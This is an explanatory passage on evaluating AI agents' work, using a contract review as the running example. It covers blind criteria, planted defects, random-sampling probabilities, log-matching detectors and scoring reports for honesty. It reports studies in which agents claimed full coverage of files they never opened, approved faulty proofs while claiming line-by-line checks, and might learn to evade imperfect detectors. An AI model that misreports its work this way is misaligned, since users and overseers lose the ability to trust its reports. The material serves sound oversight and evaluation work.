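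Whether a statement is padding depends on what the user would lose if it were deleted, so even a plain one can be worth keeping. "Clause 1: names and addresses, no issue" contains little information, but deleting it would remove the assurance that the clause is safe. A recommendation to consult a lawyer may also be useful once, but repeating it nine more times adds nothing.

The amount of deleted text shouldn't affect the score, because a padded review wastes the reader's time but can still be complete. An answer also doesn't have to be long to score well. When OpenAI compared five models on HealthBench Professional, which uses clinicians' requests, GPT-6 Astra wrote the shortest answers and had the highest score even before any adjustment for length.

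### Scoring on criteria written blind

Deleting text can't reveal what the agent left out, and a fluent review can distract a reader from its omissions. A lawyer should therefore read the contract and write the criteria for judging the review before seeing it. The lawyer shouldn't see the training rubric either, because the agent may have learned to satisfy its wording. The medical models described earlier did worse on physicians' separate criteria even as they covered more of the items in their rubrics.

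For the supply contract, the criteria could require the review to state that liability under clause 9 is unlimited and that the firm must give ninety days' notice to prevent renewal. They should also list errors the review should avoid, such as describing either clause as standard.

Smyth and colleagues used a similar method. Before running any agents, they planted defects in the files and recorded which lines a reader would need to identify each one. They then tested each defect on a model that saw only the relevant files. The model had to report the defect when it was present, and not report it when they repaired it or withheld one of the files needed to recognise it.

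A lawyer can test a criterion in a similar way by showing a colleague clause 9 alone, then a version that caps liability. If the colleague doesn't notice the unlimited liability even when reading the clause alone, an agent that misses it may not have been skimping.

Agents reported 83.2% of the planted defects when they had read all the necessary lines, and 1.8% when they hadn't. The share they missed also varied with what they opened and what they said about it:

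| What the agent did and said | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed full coverage | 58.2% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 76.8% |

Agents that opened every file still missed about a third of the defects, so a missed defect doesn't prove that an agent faked its review. The evidence is much stronger if the log also shows that the agent never opened the clause it claimed to have reviewed.

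### Examining a random sample

For each item in the sample, the evaluator should read the source and write down a conclusion before looking at the agent's. Otherwise the evaluator can easily see what they expect to see. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof, in the runs where the model approved it, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. A human reviewer could misread clause 9 in the same way.

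If a share *p* of the items are fake and the evaluator checks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

With 10% fakes and 22 checks, this is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%.

| Share of items that are fake | Checks for a 90% chance of finding one | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 14 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 2% | 114 | 149 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |

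The numbers in the table apply only if the evaluator recognises every fake. If 10% of the items are fake and the evaluator recognises only 70% of the fakes, the evaluator would need 32 checks instead of 22.

The table also assumes a very large number of items. If a review has 100 items and two are fake, 69 random checks give a 90% chance of finding at least one. If a review has ten clauses and one is fake, three random checks give only a 30% chance of finding it. The evaluator should therefore always check clauses 7 and 9, and sample only from the routine clauses.

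Finding no fakes in 22 checks doesn't show that there are none. If one turns up, the evaluator should check many more items, because the true share of fakes could be anywhere from almost zero to about 23%. The evaluator should choose the items with a random number generator after the agent has finished, so that the agent can't concentrate its effort on them.

### When people need to do the checking

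Software can do much of the matching between claims and logs. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the agent's records. It caught 87.0% of unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of its alarms were correct. When they asked the same model to find unfaithful claims without the detector, it caught 59.7%, and 78.8% of its alarms were correct. The detector's specific checks probably helped, but the two methods also differed in other ways.

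The detector still misses about one unfaithful claim in eight. Yang and colleagues recommend that people keep the final decision on matters such as security approval and releasing software. The same applies to signing a contract with unlimited liability, which the firm can't easily undo. People also need to check answers that depend on judgement not recorded in any log, such as whether a risk is acceptable to this particular firm. They should read a sample whenever the judge is new to the task, or is closely related to the agent and so may share its blind spots.

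Convincing writing can fool human readers too. Smyth and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were, and that RLHF made models more convincing to human evaluators without a matching gain in correctness. People should therefore check the review against the contract and the log rather than rely on how thorough it sounds.

Experts often disagree about individual criteria. On the HealthBench criteria mentioned earlier, the average physician's agreement with other physicians was only 0.65. Agreement seems to fall as questions require more interpretation. Two researchers who labelled the same coding problems for Tang and colleagues agreed 92% of the time on whether a problem had been resolved, 79% on what kind of problem it was and 65% on its cause.

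Percent agreement can make reviewers look more consistent than they are. If two reviewers each pass nine items in ten at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. For those two reviewers, 85% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.17. Yang and colleagues had two authors classify unfaithful claims, and their average kappa was 0.757, which is fairly high. But kappa can also look low when nearly every item gets the same verdict, so it helps to report both figures.

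At least two people should separately score the same part of the sample. If they keep disagreeing about a criterion, they should rewrite it before using it to judge the agent.

### Short answers and admitted gaps

A short review should pass if it meets the blind criteria and the log supports its claims.

Admitted gaps need more careful evaluation. In Smyth and colleagues' results, the agents that admitted leaving files unopened missed the most defects, partly because many of those admissions came from the proof review, where defects were hardest to find. An evaluator who scored only the findings would rank these honest reports below the false ones.

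Yang and colleagues suggest scoring the work and the report on it separately. They propose a test that compares overstated, accurate and excessively cautious reports of the same work. For an agent that properly reviewed six clauses, the scores could look like this:

| What the agent reports | Work | Report |
|---|---|---|
| "I reviewed all ten clauses" | 6 of 10 | Fail |
| "I reviewed clauses 1 to 6 but not 7 to 10" | 6 of 10 | Full credit |
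| "This review may be incomplete" | 6 of 10 | Partial credit |

The vague warning scores lower because it doesn't tell the firm which clauses to send to a lawyer. If the report score penalised only false statements, an agent could get full credit by saying almost nothing about its work. Even with an accurate report, the agent hasn't met a requirement to review ten clauses. If disclosure were enough, an agent could pass by admitting that it had opened no files.

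If the developer uses these scores for training, the penalty for a false claim has to reflect the chance of catching it. Suppose an admitted gap earns 0, an undetected false claim earns 1, and a detected one loses *k*. If the evaluator catches a share *d* of false claims, lying pays less than admitting the gap only when:

*k > (1 − d) ÷ d*

Checking three random clauses out of ten gives *d* = 0.3, so the penalty must exceed 2.3. If automatic matching against the log catches 90% of false claims, a penalty above 0.11 is enough. However, Yang and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it, which would lower *d* and require a larger penalty.

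According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had reduced its o3 model's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed full coverage or hid the gap in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Learning to admit that a task is impossible may not teach an agent to admit that it stopped early, so training should probably also reward candour on long tasks that the agent could have finished.
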